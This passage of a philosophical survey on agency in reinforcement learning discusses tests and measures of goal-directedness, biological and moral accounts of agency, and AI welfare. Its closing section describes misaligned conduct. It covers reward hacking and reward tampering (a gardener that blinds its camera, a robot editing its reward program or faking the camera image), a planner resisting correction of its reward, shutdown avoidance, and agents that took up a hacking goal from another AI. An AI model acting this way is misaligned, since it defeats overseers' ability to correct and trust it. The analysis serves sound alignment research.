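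The phrase "has a chance to find out" determines whether the test counts the training process or the frozen policy as an agent. Changing a mechanism means changing the situation over many repeated trials and looking at the decision rule after learning has settled. If engineers reversed DQN's joystick, it would adapt only by training again, so the training process passes and the frozen policy fails. AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues offer as a case that invites the intentional stance, would also fail once its training had stopped. A planner like the one in the two-step example is an exception, because it can adapt without retraining.

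However, the test does not seem to separate RL from supervised learning. If someone swapped the labels for "panda" and "badger" and trained AlexNet again, it would learn to give the new labels. It wouldn't respond to the swap if its outputs had no effect on its training score. AlexNet's training process would therefore count as an agent, with the label as its decision and the training score as its utility. Butlin excludes AlexNet because its training is insensitive to the later effects of its outputs, but this test doesn't require that sensitivity, since the mouse makes only one choice.

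Kenton and colleagues also applied their method to an actor-critic system, in which an actor chooses actions using a critic's estimates of their reward. They found two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is how closely its estimates match the actual reward. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic's estimates has a single agent whose utility is the reward. Whether "the agent aims at reward" is true may therefore depend on whether "the agent" means the whole training system or the actor inside it.

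The procedure makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. If a person and a robot share exactly the same utility, it merges them into one agent. It can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own utility only through another agent's reaction. And if the modeller left $U$ out of the mouse's diagram, the mouse's position would appear to be what the mouse wanted.

Kenton and colleagues adopt Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons", but their test is less instrumentalist than Orseau and colleagues'. Whether the mouse would change its behaviour is a causal fact about the mouse and its learning, and does not depend on how useful someone finds a description. The test still requires less of an agent than the realists behind the standard theory of action do, because a system can adapt without having beliefs or desires.

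### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* returns to prediction but replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The tester supplies a policy, access to its environment, and a utility function $\mathcal{U}$ that the policy might be serving. For each level of performance, the method constructs the most random policy that does that well. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how good it is at the supposed goal. In the usual RL setting, these policies have the form

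$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, Q_\beta(s,a)}$$

where $Q_\beta$ is a version of the action values from Q-learning and $\beta$ measures how rational the policy is. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, at high values it nearly always picks the best action, and at negative values it deliberately does badly. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's actions than random guessing does:

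$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)\right]$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions.

For example, a mouse might see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and go towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gets $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since a policy with a negative $\beta$ predicts it perfectly. The paper notes that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

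Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a mouse that made ten such choices could score 6.9. The paper interprets the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed, and longer tasks can provide more evidence. This makes it hard to compare an Atari player's score with a mouse's, or to conclude that the one with the higher score is more of an agent.

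The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which a system earns 10 points on a goal square, loses 10 on cliff squares, loses 1 elsewhere, and sometimes gets blown towards the cliff. The researchers computed two scores. One used the actual reward as the utility function. The other used a neural network to search for whichever utility function over squares gave the highest score. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the best policy for each version:

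| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first score mostly fell as the goal got easier, though it rose slightly at the end. More policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at the goal. The second score stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those. In the first row, the search found a utility function that did worse than the actual reward, so the search can miss the best answer. The paper describes such results as lower bounds.

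In the other experiment, the researchers made policies act randomly more often, and both scores fell towards 0. When policies took random actions 10% of the time, the score was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. So the utility function that best predicts a policy may not be the one its designers intended it to pursue.

A system's MEG score depends heavily on the target that the tester chooses. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to take the actions that it takes, so the paper warns against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If the tester leaves out the variable that a system is optimizing for, the score can be misleadingly low. MEG also has trouble separating means from ends. When a system can influence next week only through tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's outcomes is at least as high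 as its score for next week's. A tester can therefore measure tomorrow's outcomes instead of waiting a week, but Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the ice can separate means from ends where MEG can't.

MEG also measures behaviour only in the situations where the system operates. In the CoinRun training levels, for example, the scores for reaching the coin and for reaching the end wall would have been hard to tell apart. The paper suggests combining MEG with the kind of environment changes that Kenton and colleagues use. It also suggests including a network's hidden states in the utility function in future work, so that the score reflects more than behaviour.

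### Is there a fact to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with cases where behaviour can't affect whether a goal is met. In a grid with no cheese, no strategy is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. Likewise, no strategy is better than another for a stone that can't move, or for a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. They worry that a behavioural definition will count anything as directed at goals it can't influence.

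These cases are weak objections to MEG. If every action leads to the same utility, the method constructs only the random policy, so every behaviour scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this for the missing cheese, but object that all behaviours are then "equally" goal-directed. They are equal only in that each scores 0. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may still want cheese, but its movements give no evidence of this, and MEG is meant to measure only such evidence.

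Their question about which goal a mouse has is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Devaluation tests like those on rats can rule out some of these goals, and replacing the cheese with a yellow block would rule out others. But there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, and a score for "getting cheese" doesn't show which of the remaining goals the mouse has. This is a good reason to report which alternatives a test compared, but a weaker reason to think the test measured nothing, since a mouse can clearly be after cheese rather than olives even if it is unclear whether it cares about the brand.

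Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each decide where to go while anticipating the other's decision. The causal graph then contains a loop, and solving the resulting game can take time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They conclude that accounting for mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to model. A tester could still hold the second mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. This would give a score against that particular rival but miss much of the mutual anticipation involved in bluffing.

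Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then gave the raw weights to a second classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task each network had learned. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded. That conclusion seems too strong because, as they stress, networks that do the same job can have very different weights. The experiment shows that one way of detecting a task failed. Bush and colleagues' probes, which used the Sokoban network's activity instead of its weights, did find its planned routes. Routes aren't goals, but the result shows that examining a network's internals can work. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is stronger when they cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task rather than one particular goal. A search for a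 stored representation of a particular goal, such as the cheese, could miss a system that works this way.

Their philosophical objection is that Dennett's stance allows several equally good interpretations of the same system, so anyone who builds a test on it can no longer claim to measure an objective property. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That is a fair description of MEG and of Orseau and colleagues' test. But once someone has specified the model and the alternatives, how well the model predicts does not depend on the observer, just as the thermostat's status is settled once someone has chosen a reference frame. The objection does count against treating a high score as proof of an inner desire, and a realist would need other evidence for that.

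Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting systems in realistic simulations and watching what they do instead of measuring goals, though they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions. Their recommendation is sensible for someone worried about harm, but it doesn't avoid the original problem, because the researcher still has to decide which patterns of behaviour to look for and whether they would persist outside the simulation.

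### Measuring influence without goals

Since goals cause so much trouble, some researchers measure only how a system and its environment affect each other. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the amount of influence that a system's actions can have on what it later observes. A car with a full tank has more of it than a car with an empty one. The definition uses *mutual information*, $I(X;Y)$, which is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, often measured in bits. In the original version, with actions $A$ and observations $O$,

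$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,O_n)$$

According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), this requires a system that can commit to $n$ actions in advance, and Capdepuy's 2011 version added feedback so that a system can respond to what it sees as it acts.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, add a matching measure of influence in the other direction. A system's *plasticity* is how much its observations affect its actions. Over a whole interaction of $n$ steps in a given environment, the two quantities for a particular system are

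$$\text{empowerment} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}\,;\,O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}), \qquad \text{plasticity} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1}\,;\,A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

where $A_{1:i}$ means the first $i$ actions. One can also take the maximum over a set of policies, to find out how much influence a system could have, or over a set of environments, to find out how much it could be influenced.

The two formulas are nearly the same with the letters swapped, and Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, Bob observes Alice's actions, so her power over him is his responsiveness to her. They also prove that the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same period has an upper limit, so the agent can't maximise both. In their example, a mouse walks through a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In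 the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can only react. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely. In the rooms between, the more control the mouse has over the light, the less it can learn from it.

They speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. Of the earlier cases, this rules out a robot that moves at random, which has no plasticity because it ignores what it observes. It also rules out AlexNet, which has no empowerment because its labels don't affect which picture comes next. A thermostat in a draughty house has both properties and so counts as an agent, as does a typical bandit learner, which Butlin would exclude. The proposal relies on a minimal philosophical theory of agency, which requires two-way interaction across a boundary but not the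 goal or norm that Barandiaran and colleagues require.

The mirror result also means that if DQN has both plasticity and empowerment, so does the Atari game, because each one's plasticity is the other's empowerment. The proposal therefore counts the game as an agent whenever it counts DQN as one. Counting both sides as agents is reasonable for Alice and Bob, but it is strange when one side is Pong. Excluding Pong would require a condition that the two formulas leave out, such as having a goal.

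Randomness also affects whether a system passes. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its actions fully determine what it observes. By the same symmetry, a deterministic policy considered alone has zero empowerment. A frozen DQN that always takes its highest-rated action would then fail, although it controls the game very well. It passes only if one counts what other policies could have done with the same joystick.

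"Plasticity" usually refers to learning, but here it includes any response to observations, so a frozen policy can have a lot of it. Abel and colleagues point out that one could instead measure how observations affect a system's choice of policy, or its internal state. A frozen policy would have no plasticity under the first of these alternatives, because observations never change it.

### An agent in a T-maze

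*Active Inference* uses empowerment to grade agency. Following Davidson, it defines an agent as a system whose beliefs and desires cause and explain what it does. Its test is a simple maze in which a system can go left, go right, or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other a shock. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the cue shows which. Once the system goes left or right, it stays there and keeps getting the same result.

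The researchers gave the system correct beliefs, set by hand, about what each action would lead to, and calculated empowerment from those beliefs. At the start, left and right both lead to an even chance of cheese or shock, so the three actions have only two distinguishable results. Empowerment is therefore $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, which the paper calls intermediate agency. In a trap, every action has the same result, so empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, or low agency. After the cue, the system knows the result of each of its three actions, so empowerment rises to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, or high agency.

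The example shows how information can increase control. But the paper's measurement makes little use of the beliefs and desires in its definition. The formula leaves out desires, so a system with the same beliefs that moved at random would get the same scores in the same places. The paper also considers "actual" empowerment, which takes preferences into account by counting only what a system would choose. On that measure, a system that loves cheese always has 0 bits, because it will certainly visit the cue and then go to the cheese. A system that reliably pursues what it wants would therefore count as having no agency.

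The scores also depend on how the researchers describe the maze. A standard software version records position, reward and cue separately, which gives 24 possible observations. Every action then has a distinguishable result, so empowerment is at its maximum before the system has learned anything. The researchers built their smaller version for this reason, and they suggest counting only the observations that a system has preferences about.

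Even with the right observations, the three grades depend on where the system is in the maze as much as on the system itself. When it walks into the trap, its score falls from 1 bit to 0, though its goals and its way of choosing stay the same. Dung, who counts efficacy as a dimension of agency, could accept that the system has become less of an agent. On the Davidsonian definition that the paper starts from, the system still has its beliefs and desires and lacks only a way to act on them.

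## Goals of its own: life, responsibility and moral standing

The system in that maze prefers cheese to shocks because its designers gave it that preference, and DQN learned to score points because engineers used the score as its reward. Many critics think that a system whose goals come from other people can't be a real agent, an objection Cossette-Lefebvre made at the IVADO symposium. According to Facal, Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals use AI, drew a similar contrast there from Aristotle, between living things, which have a source of purpose within them, and artefacts, which get their purposes from someone else.

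Sebo's warning against a stricter standard for AI suggests the reply that people didn't choose their first goals either. Nobody decides at birth to want milk and warmth. A designer has plans for a machine, whereas evolution has none for us, but if parents could pick genes that made their child love music, her love of music would still be her own. It is therefore hard to see why a goal's origin should matter by itself.

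The reply is weaker against the objection that an RL system has nothing at stake in reaching its goal, or that it can't reconsider the goal. A person who never chose to want food will still starve without it, and she can also decide to fast. Biological accounts of agency focus on what is at stake, while the main argument about responsibility concerns whether an RL system could ever change its goal.

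### Why staying alive might matter

An agent, unlike a planet following the laws of nature, can fail at what it is doing, so there must be some standard that it can fail to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that this standard has to come from the system itself, not from an observer who finds its behaviour useful. A living cell falls apart if the processes that sustain one another stop, so some conditions are good or bad for it whether or not anyone observes it.

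A person with Parkinson's disease produces her own tremors, but on this account the tremors aren't actions, because they don't respond to any norm that she generates. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays within the range it needs, but the cat is the one acting. A bacterium that swims towards food qualifies as an agent, because it controls its own movement and needs food to survive.

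Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a system that only optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. This excludes DQN. Losing every ball lowers DQN's score and changes its weights, but it doesn't threaten anything that keeps DQN running. On their account, a norm can start outside the individual, as social norms do, as long as the individual takes it on and is affected by success or failure. An agent also doesn't have to be alive.

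*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency to self-maintaining systems, from the earliest cells to people. At the IVADO symposium, Barandiaran said that large language models lack this kind of organisation despite their remarkable abilities, and suggested that current AI is better understood as "intelligence without agency". If he is right, making a model more capable won't bring it closer to being an agent.

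Bergerot used nearly the same conditions as Barandiaran and concluded that RL partly meets them. Their verdicts depend on what it takes for an outcome to matter to the agent itself. A reward function gives a system a standard that it can meet or miss, which can count as a rudimentary norm if the requirement is read loosely. Barandiaran also requires that missing the standard affect whether the system can keep going.

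### A robot that has to stay charged

Suppose a battery-powered robot earns a reward of 1 for every minute that its battery stays above 20%, and learns by RL to find charging points around a building. Barandiaran and colleagues want models of agency to include feedback between behaviour and self-maintenance, so that the agent "benefits" or "suffers" from what it does. The robot seems to have this feedback, because it needs charge to move and has to move to recharge.

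But charging maintains very little of the robot. It could sit with a flat battery for a year and still work once recharged, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, observe that in basic living systems, building oneself and acting on one's surroundings are two aspects of the same organisation, because the cell's movements are part of its metabolism. Driving to a charging point doesn't build the robot's wheels. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, holds that autonomous agency requires both a built-in goal and "organisational closure", meaning roughly that a system's parts produce and maintain one another. The robot has at most the goal, and Farnsworth thinks that only organisms have shown both so far.

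The robot's reward is also separate from its need for charge. If engineers reversed the reward, the robot would be rewarded for breaking down and would learn to drain its battery. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem acts as an external constraint if it regulates behaviour by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole system. By this standard, the reward calculation is an external constraint even if it runs on a chip inside the robot.

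This last argument may exclude too much, because an animal's reflexes also follow fairly fixed rules, which suit the animal's needs only because evolution shaped them. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of reflexes open. A better reason for excluding the robot is that it doesn't produce or repair itself. Self-production and self-repair are matters of degree, and a robot that used its energy to replace its own worn parts would be a stronger candidate for agency.

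RL makes little difference to any of this. A robot hard-wired to drive to the nearest charger at 20% battery would keep itself going in the same way, though it might cope less well in an unfamiliar building. On the biological accounts, the robot lacks the right kind of body, and more training won't supply one. Moreno argues in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* that anyone who wants to build artificial agents has fundamental lessons to learn from how biology produced natural ones.

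### Rebuilding RL from evolution

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, by Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon, looks for a biological foundation for RL. They say that when an engineer supplies the reward function, the system's normativity is "borrowed, not generated". Some engineers add rewards for curiosity or empowerment so that a system explores without being set a task. Hamidi and Deacon reply that this only replaces one human-designed objective with another.

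Hamidi and Deacon would also change how RL describes learning. RL usually treats learning as a search for the best policy, but they think adaptation, like evolution, involves generating variety as well as improving what already exists. Species move into new niches and alter them, and they survive if they are good enough, even if they aren't the best possible. Hamidi and Deacon draw on theories in which patterns of brain activity are copied with variations and compete, so that something like evolution happens within a single lifetime. This process could produce new reward functions as well as new actions.

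One of their arguments against reward maximisation seems not to apply to the reward hypothesis, which concerns the preferences of one agent. They point out that nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass, because each suits its own niche, and they conclude that no single number can represent the ultimate goal of living things. But a grasshopper could rank all of its own options even if no ranking covered both grasshoppers and grass.

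In their main argument, Hamidi and Deacon trace goals back to their source. In an animal, reward may come from keeping quantities such as body temperature near set points, which evolution provides. But they argue that evolution itself needs explaining, because it requires things that already survive and reproduce. So they look for the simplest physical system that keeps itself going.

Hamidi and Deacon's candidate for a system with goals of its own is a hypothetical "autogen", which resembles a virus that doesn't need a host. They exclude a candle flame because it uses up what sustains it as fast as it can. The autogen combines catalysts that speed up one another's production with molecules that assemble themselves into a container. Either process alone would run until it had used up the conditions it depends on. But the catalysts also help to produce the container molecules, so containers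 tend to form around the catalysts and limit their activity. If the container breaks, the catalysts can become active again and build another. The autogen can succeed or fail at persisting, and Hamidi and Deacon say that this standard is the autogen's own.

Hamidi and Deacon conclude that a formal theory of the agent in RL has to start from an embodied system with something to lose. They admit that they haven't shown how such a process could start evolution in a brain, and that it wouldn't be enough to explain human agency. They still call it necessary, which doesn't follow from their account of where goals first came from. Birds can fly because of evolution, but aeroplanes can fly without having evolved. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that an aeroplane serves only its makers' purposes. This may be true, but it assumes that a purpose from outside can't become the system's own, which is what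 they needed to show.

### Whether an RL agent can deserve blame

Sripada doesn't require an agent to be alive, and he accepts that a complex RL agent could deliberate, plan and control itself. He argues that it still couldn't be truly responsible for what it does:

1. A designer or biology has to fix an RL agent's reward function before learning starts.
2. An agent that knows what its actions lead to, and makes no mistakes, can choose only what the reward function favours.
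3. Learning can't correct the reward function, because the reward function determines what counts as an improvement.
4. So an agent with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently do good instead, and it can't learn its way to a better reward function.
5. Intuitively, such an agent isn't responsible for the bad things it does.

In his example, the reward is 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent might reach the grapes by accident, or because it wrongly expects to find cheese there, but it can't go to them when it knows where everything is and is acting competently. Similarly, an agent whose reward function favoured harming people over helping them could help them only by accident or by mistake.

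The reward function doesn't have to mention particular objects. Evolution may have made people enjoy athletic skill and the company of family and friends. Someone who watches the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with his father can then become attached to the team, even though evolution didn't equip anyone to enjoy Lions victories. Sripada thinks that in such cases only the basis on which people form attachments is fixed in advance.

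Sripada contrasts this with two older arguments against moral responsibility. Peter van Inwagen's argument relies on determinism, the view that the distant past and the laws of nature together determine what you do, and on the fact that you control neither. Galen Strawson's relies on the requirement that to be responsible for acting on a desire, you must also be responsible for having it. Sripada says his own argument needs neither determinism nor Strawson's requirement.

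He considers several ways to give the RL agent goals of its own. Putting it in a much larger world gives it more routes to cheese but no reason to prefer grapes. Making it sometimes choose at random only makes it less predictable. The agent could also learn its reward function, but it would then need a higher-order reward function to determine which reward functions are better, and someone would have to fix that one in advance.

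A more sophisticated agent might get reward for doing whatever morality requires, and have to work out what that is. It might start with the principle that it may deceive people for its own gain, ask whether it could rationally will this as a universal law, and give the principle up. This agent can revise its moral views. But engineers could instead have built an agent that gets reward for whatever serves its selfish interests. That agent could follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion, but the conclusion would not motivate it.

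The last proposal compares reward functions with the beliefs people hold before they see any evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time. One person starts 90% confident that it is biased, and another only 10%. After 40 tosses with 32 heads, both should be more than 99% confident that it is biased, according to Bayes' rule. If different starting beliefs can converge, perhaps different starting reward functions can too.

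Sripada replies that this comparison matches up the wrong parts. Beliefs correspond to RL's value estimates, since evidence changes beliefs as experience changes value estimates. The reward function corresponds to the rule that scores beliefs for accuracy. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between a person's confidence and the truth. If you are 80% confident of rain, you score 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who watches coin tosses can change her beliefs about the coin, but she can't learn from them to prefer inaccurate beliefs.

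This seems right about RL, but it may prove less about responsibility. Suppose a businessman cares only about profit. In Sripada's sense, he can't knowingly and competently give up profit to help someone. Many people would blame him precisely because he cares about nothing else. They could say that an inability excuses someone when it stops him from doing what he wants, but not when it consists of wanting the wrong things. Sripada would then have to explain why it is unfair to blame someone for concerns he didn't choose and can't revise, which would bring his argument closer to Strawson's than he intends.

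His argument also starts from agents with bad reward functions. Someone could accept what he says about them and still think an agent deserves praise for doing good, even if it could not have learned to want anything else. Even if an RL agent never deserves punishment, penalties during training can change what it does.

The second step is harder to apply to a trained policy that doesn't pursue reward. The CoinRun character ran skilfully past the coin that its designers had rewarded. Sripada could call this a mistake, since the character's value estimates were wrong about where the reward was. But that would define "competent" as good at earning reward, and the character was competent at something else. If engineers rewarded a system for a harmful result that always came with a helpful one in training, the system might learn to pursue the helpful one. After training, it could skilfully do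 good even though its reward function was bad.

One could restate the argument in terms of the learned goal, which the system didn't choose either. But while the system is still in training, further rewards can change that goal, so it isn't immutable. Once the policy is frozen, its goal is fixed, but so is everything else about it, and the reward function no longer affects it. The original argument fits a planner best, because a planner uses its reward function to make each choice.

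Sripada accepts that if people are RL agents, they aren't truly responsible for what they do either. He finds it plausible that people are RL agents, citing RL models of economic choice, attention, memory and deliberation, but he calls this an open empirical question. Some readers will be more confident that certain people deserve blame than that his premises are true, and will take this result as a reason to reject a premise. Others might deny that reward is the final standard for people. On de Font-Reaulx's theory, for example, a person can discover that a reward signal misled her about what was worth wanting. Sripada could answer that she would still be tracking some quantity she didn't choose.

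### Agency, consciousness and moral standing

An RL system might deserve protection even if it can't deserve blame. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes moral agents, who can have duties to others, from moral patients, who matter for their own sake. A baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Whether a system is conscious is a separate question, about whether it feels like anything to be that system. A robot could perhaps pursue goals without feeling anything, and a creature might feel pain it can do nothing about.

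Long and colleagues describe two routes by which AI systems might soon become moral patients, one based on consciousness and the other on "robust agency". Robust agency roughly covers the two levels that Sebo places above minimal agency. The second route has two premises, that robust agency is enough to make something a moral patient and that some AI systems will soon have it. Long and colleagues claim only a realistic possibility that both are true. They set aside very simple RL agents, such as those that play tic-tac-toe, but note that some people might think even these qualify as moral patients.

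Long and colleagues base their case for the first premise partly on a well-known theory of welfare, which holds that your life goes better when your desires are satisfied, whether or not you notice. This would explain how someone could harm the dead, for example by ignoring their wishes. An AI system with desires could then have interests without being conscious. The comparison is imperfect, because the dead were once conscious and cared about those wishes. Long and colleagues accept that this argument is more controversial than the one based on consciousness, which many philosophers think moral patients must have.

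On this theory of welfare, frustrating a desire that engineers designed could harm a system just as much as frustrating one that evolved. But the system has to have desires. Long and colleagues consider RL a promising foundation for robust agency and give examples of systems that plan. Director learns to break a task into subgoals. Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy, predicts what the other players will do and changes its plans after talking to them. A realist about mental states could accept all this and still ask whether Cicero wants to win.

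Agency is also relevant to arguments that base moral standing on consciousness. Long and colleagues list 14 possible indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories, including the capacity to learn from feedback and pursue goals. Many RL systems have this capacity, at least in a simple form. The capacity alone is weak evidence of consciousness, because the theories also require other features, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout a system.

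### Whether RL systems could feel anything

Tomasik argued in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* that the RL programs of 2014 already had very small but nonzero moral importance. He reasons that sentience comes in degrees and that RL algorithms are simplified versions of processes in animal brains that bear on an animal's welfare. The comparison with brains has good support, since short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain closely match the temporal difference error, the quantity $\delta$ that drives Q-learning.

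A similarity between brains and programs doesn't always matter morally, since people and computers can both add numbers. Tomasik thinks RL is different because rewards indicate what is good or bad for an animal. He distinguishes between liking, wanting and learning. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, its dopamine rises at the cue, but the pleasure comes mainly from eating. He therefore suggests that liking might correspond to the reward itself, learning to $\delta$, and wanting to the system's tendency to act. This leaves open which of the three matters morally.

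Tomasik argues that sentience comes in degrees because, if it had appeared all at once, completely unconscious parents would have had a child who grew up to be fully conscious with a brain only slightly different from theirs. This is a good argument against a sharp line, but it doesn't show that simple programs have any sentience. Baldness comes in degrees too, and a man with a full head of hair isn't slightly bald. Tomasik adds that even people who think consciousness is all-or-nothing should give some probability to RL programs having experiences that matter morally. That is hard to deny, but one could say the same of a pocket calculator, so it gives little guidance without an estimate of that probability.

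Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk he gave at the UMass Amherst symposium, asks what a state needs besides consciousness in order to feel good or bad. He proposes that it must pick out something that is happening or that the system imagines, and motivate a response that amounts to evaluating it. If touching a bruise hurts, you stop touching it. If past conditioning simply makes you turn left at a junction, you haven't evaluated the junction. He adds, more tentatively, that such a state feeds into further thought and doesn't cause action directly. He then applies these conditions to several systems:

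| System | What happens in it | Butlin's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A simple feedforward network in model-free training | The reward changes its weights after it has processed the input | The reward doesn't give it an experience that evaluates the input |
| A network trained by "algorithm distillation" | It can link past rewards to earlier observations and actions, and this affects what it does next | An experience caused by reward isn't ruled out |
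| AlphaGo's value network | It evaluates possible future positions, which affects the choice of move | A candidate, even with no reward or learning |
| DQN | It outputs a value for each action | More like a feeling of motivation |

The first row is a problem for Tomasik's suggestion that liking might correspond to the incoming reward, because the reward comes too late to affect how such a network processes the input. The AlphaGo example suggests that a frozen policy could be a better candidate than a system that is still learning. Butlin treats consciousness as a further requirement, so none of these assessments shows that a system feels anything.

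Someone who accepts the biological accounts might object that nothing can be good or bad for a system that doesn't maintain itself. Butlin replies that some of animals' good and bad experiences are connected with reproduction. Mating doesn't keep an animal alive and can even shorten its life. He thinks that conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes behind animals' good and bad experiences. His opponents could still say that these processes include metabolism, which a copy of the brain's computations would leave out. If they are right, training the charging robot with RL would not make a low battery feel bad to it.

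## How agency enters value alignment and safety

The charging robot could cause trouble whether or not a low battery feels bad to it. Suppose cleaners unplug its charger every evening, and the robot learns that parking across the doorway keeps them out. It can learn this without fearing a low battery, because its training reinforces whatever keeps the battery above 20%. *Value alignment* means making what an AI system pursues match what people want or ought to want, and much of the research on it concerns behaviour of this kind.

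The usual argument from agency to risk begins with a system that pursues an objective over time. If the objective is wrong, greater skill makes the results worse. A capable enough system might also interfere with the source of its reward, or gain power and avoid shutdown, because doing so serves its objective. These steps require different kinds of agency, and critics accept some and reject others. None requires consciousness, and Chan and colleagues set aside both consciousness and moral agency when they discuss the harms of agentic systems. Moral responsibility matters for deciding who should answer for the harm, but a system can do a lot of damage without being morally responsible for it.

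### The wrong objective

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how engineers tried to train a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick when it let go, and the system learned to stand the red brick on end and release it.

An image classifier trained on wrong labels also makes mistakes, but it repeats ones that people put into its data. The Lego system found a mistake that nobody had shown it, because its designers had specified only what counted as success. A system needs very little agency to do this. A bandit learner, which Butlin doesn't count as an agent, could learn to show people the headlines that make them angriest if it was rewarded for clicks. A system that learns over longer stretches can go wrong in more ways, since it can also find actions that look harmless now and bring reward later.

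A system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun experiments showed, and a system with a good goal can still be dangerous. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even the pizza drone is unsafe if its map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address.

A system can pursue a harmful goal that isn't its own in any deep sense. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares robots with employees, whose employers have to design wages that make them work in the company's interest. Unlike an employee, a robot doesn't start with interests that may conflict with the company's. The conflict arises because nobody can write a reward function that gives the right incentive in every situation. So even if Barandiaran is right that DQN's norms come from outside it, that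 would offer no protection. In July 2026, according to Levine, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a person.

### Tampering with the reward

Another of Thorstad's examples is a simulated gardener that lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Its reward function still worked as written, but the information going into it no longer reflected the state of the garden.

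Tom Everitt and colleagues, who analysed reward tampering with causal diagrams, distinguish tampering with the reward function's input from changing the function itself. Suppose a program looks at a camera image of a bin and gives a robot 1 point for each piece of rubbish inside. The robot could tamper with the input by holding a picture of a full bin in front of the camera, or it could change the function by editing the program so that an empty bin earns 1,000 points.

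Whether a planner has a reason to edit the program depends on how it scores its plans. If it tries to maximise the program's future output, it has a strong reason to make the edit. If it scores each predicted future with its current reward function, a future with an edited program and no rubbish in the bin scores 0, so the planner has no reason to make the edit. However, if the designers of this second kind of robot later try to correct a mistake in the reward function, the robot may predict that it will collect less of what it currently values and so have a reason to stop them. This design also doesn't prevent the trick with the picture, because the current reward function also relies on the camera image being accurate.

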